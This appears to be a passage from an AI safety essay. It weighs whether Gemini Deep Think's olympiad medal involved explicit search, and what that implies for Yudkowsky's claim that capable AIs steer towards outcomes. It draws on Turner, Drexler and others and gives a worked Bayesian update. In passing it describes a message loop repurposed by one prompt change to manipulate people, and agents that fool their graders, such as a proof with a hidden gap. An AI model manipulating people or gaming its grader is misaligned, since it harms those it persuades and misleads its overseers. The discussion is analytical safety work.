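Yudkowsky and Ngo discussed a similar case, in which a planner only solves problems about imaginary situations. Yudkowsky agreed that it might be somewhat safer, but said it would be "one line of outer shell command away" from being dangerous, because someone could describe the real situation to it as a hypothetical one. Changing one line of the scoring prompt was likewise enough to turn the message loop from checking grammar to manipulating people.

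This reply works better against some systems than others. AlphaProof's network could not usefully rank messages by how persuasive they are, because it was built to read only Lean states. The message loop needed a model that could predict how a colleague would react, and Gemini can attempt such predictions. Deep Think's safety in this respect would therefore depend on the standard somebody gave it.

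Being able to answer a question about outcomes is also different from wanting an outcome. A comment on *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting* describes a hypothetical system that is good at working out which action would produce the most X. If it answers just as well when someone asks about Y, it's unclear that it wants either. Similarly, the message loop selects for agreement under one prompt and grammar under another, with no sign that it wants either.

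The post *IABIED Paradigm Confusion and Overconfidence* criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares's book using their own division of intelligence into predicting and steering. It argues that AI has plenty of room to get better at predicting without getting much better at steering. Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything*, doubts our intuition about what intelligence is like, because every intelligence that shaped it came from biological evolution, and AI arises differently.

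Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, questions whether maximisation is a good description of decision-making. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, he says that humans trivially maximise some objective, because one can always define an objective that equals 1 if the history of the universe turns out exactly as it did and 0 otherwise. But he doesn't think this is a good way to describe people and their goals. One could likewise say that Deep Think maximises an objective that gives 1 to the proof it wrote and 0 to every other text. Such an objective can be defined for any system, including a broken one, so it can't be evidence that a system plans.

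Turner has also argued against designing an agent to search for the plan that a grader rates highest. If the grader estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce, the agent is aiming for a high estimate, so a plan that fools the grader serves it as well as one that produces diamonds. The long proof with the hidden gap is a small-scale example of the same problem. Turner instead proposes an agent that cares about the diamonds themselves and plans accordingly.

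Even so, Turner doesn't think choosing among outcomes is safe. In the same interview he says that if a system graded possible futures by a single objective and picked the best, very few objectives would avoid catastrophe. But he doesn't think good thinking has to work that way. A defender of planning could answer that a system facing a new problem has no past behaviour to copy and may not get many attempts, so it has to compare predicted results somehow. That seems right for some problems, but it doesn't follow that the system must compare every available plan or choose by a single score.

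### How far either verdict moves the claim

If Deep Think does search explicitly, the second premise of the argument from the medal is false. But this would be very little evidence that capable AIs will steer the world, because a system that picks the soundest of several proofs is only selecting texts by their validity.

If Deep Think doesn't search explicitly, the consequences depend on which version of the claim one has in mind.

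| Version of the claim | If Deep Think searches | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Solving olympiad problems requires explicit search | Survives this case | Refuted |
| Solving them requires something to evaluate where steps lead, perhaps inside the network | Survives, with slight support | Survives, because the evaluation could be internal |
| AIs that can do long, unfamiliar work in the world will tend to steer towards outcomes | Hardly changes | Hardly changes |

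Yudkowsky's remark about an "Alpha-Zero-like outer framework" comes close to the first version. If Deep Think wrote its proofs without such a framework, he would have been wrong about how a language model could do mathematics at this level. But he was talking about superhuman theorem proving, and a score that some teenagers also reach doesn't fully test that. Brenner and colleagues did put a tree search around Deep Think for the cosmic-string problem, which was open research.

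The book's supplement states something close to the third version, and the medal is weak evidence for or against it. Suppose someone gives that version even odds of being true. Because Yudkowsky had allowed for a theorem prover without worldly goals, this person thinks a medal without explicit search would be almost as likely if the claim were true (60%, say) as if it were false (70%). Learning that Deep Think did not search should then lower their confidence from 50% to 46%, and learning that it did should raise it to 57%. These inputs are invented, and someone who thought the claim made a medal without search very unlikely would have to change their mind much more.

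The change from AlphaProof in 2024 to Deep Think in 2025 may matter more for Yudkowsky's worry than whether either system searched. The theorem provers he thought less dangerous had shallow pattern-recognition networks and a separate search, though he did not call even those safe in general. AlphaProof is fairly close to that description, with its Lean-only network and external tree search. Deep Think is further from it because its results come from a general-purpose model that can read about people and write to them.

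In 2021 he also doubted that the first dangerous AI would look exactly like GPT-3, partly because nobody could run GPT-3 "at a greater search depth", as one could with DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero. He expected the dangerous system to become more capable when someone turned up a dial. Luong and Mirrokni's graphs show that Deep Think's results improve with more computation, so Deep Think has a dial of roughly this kind.
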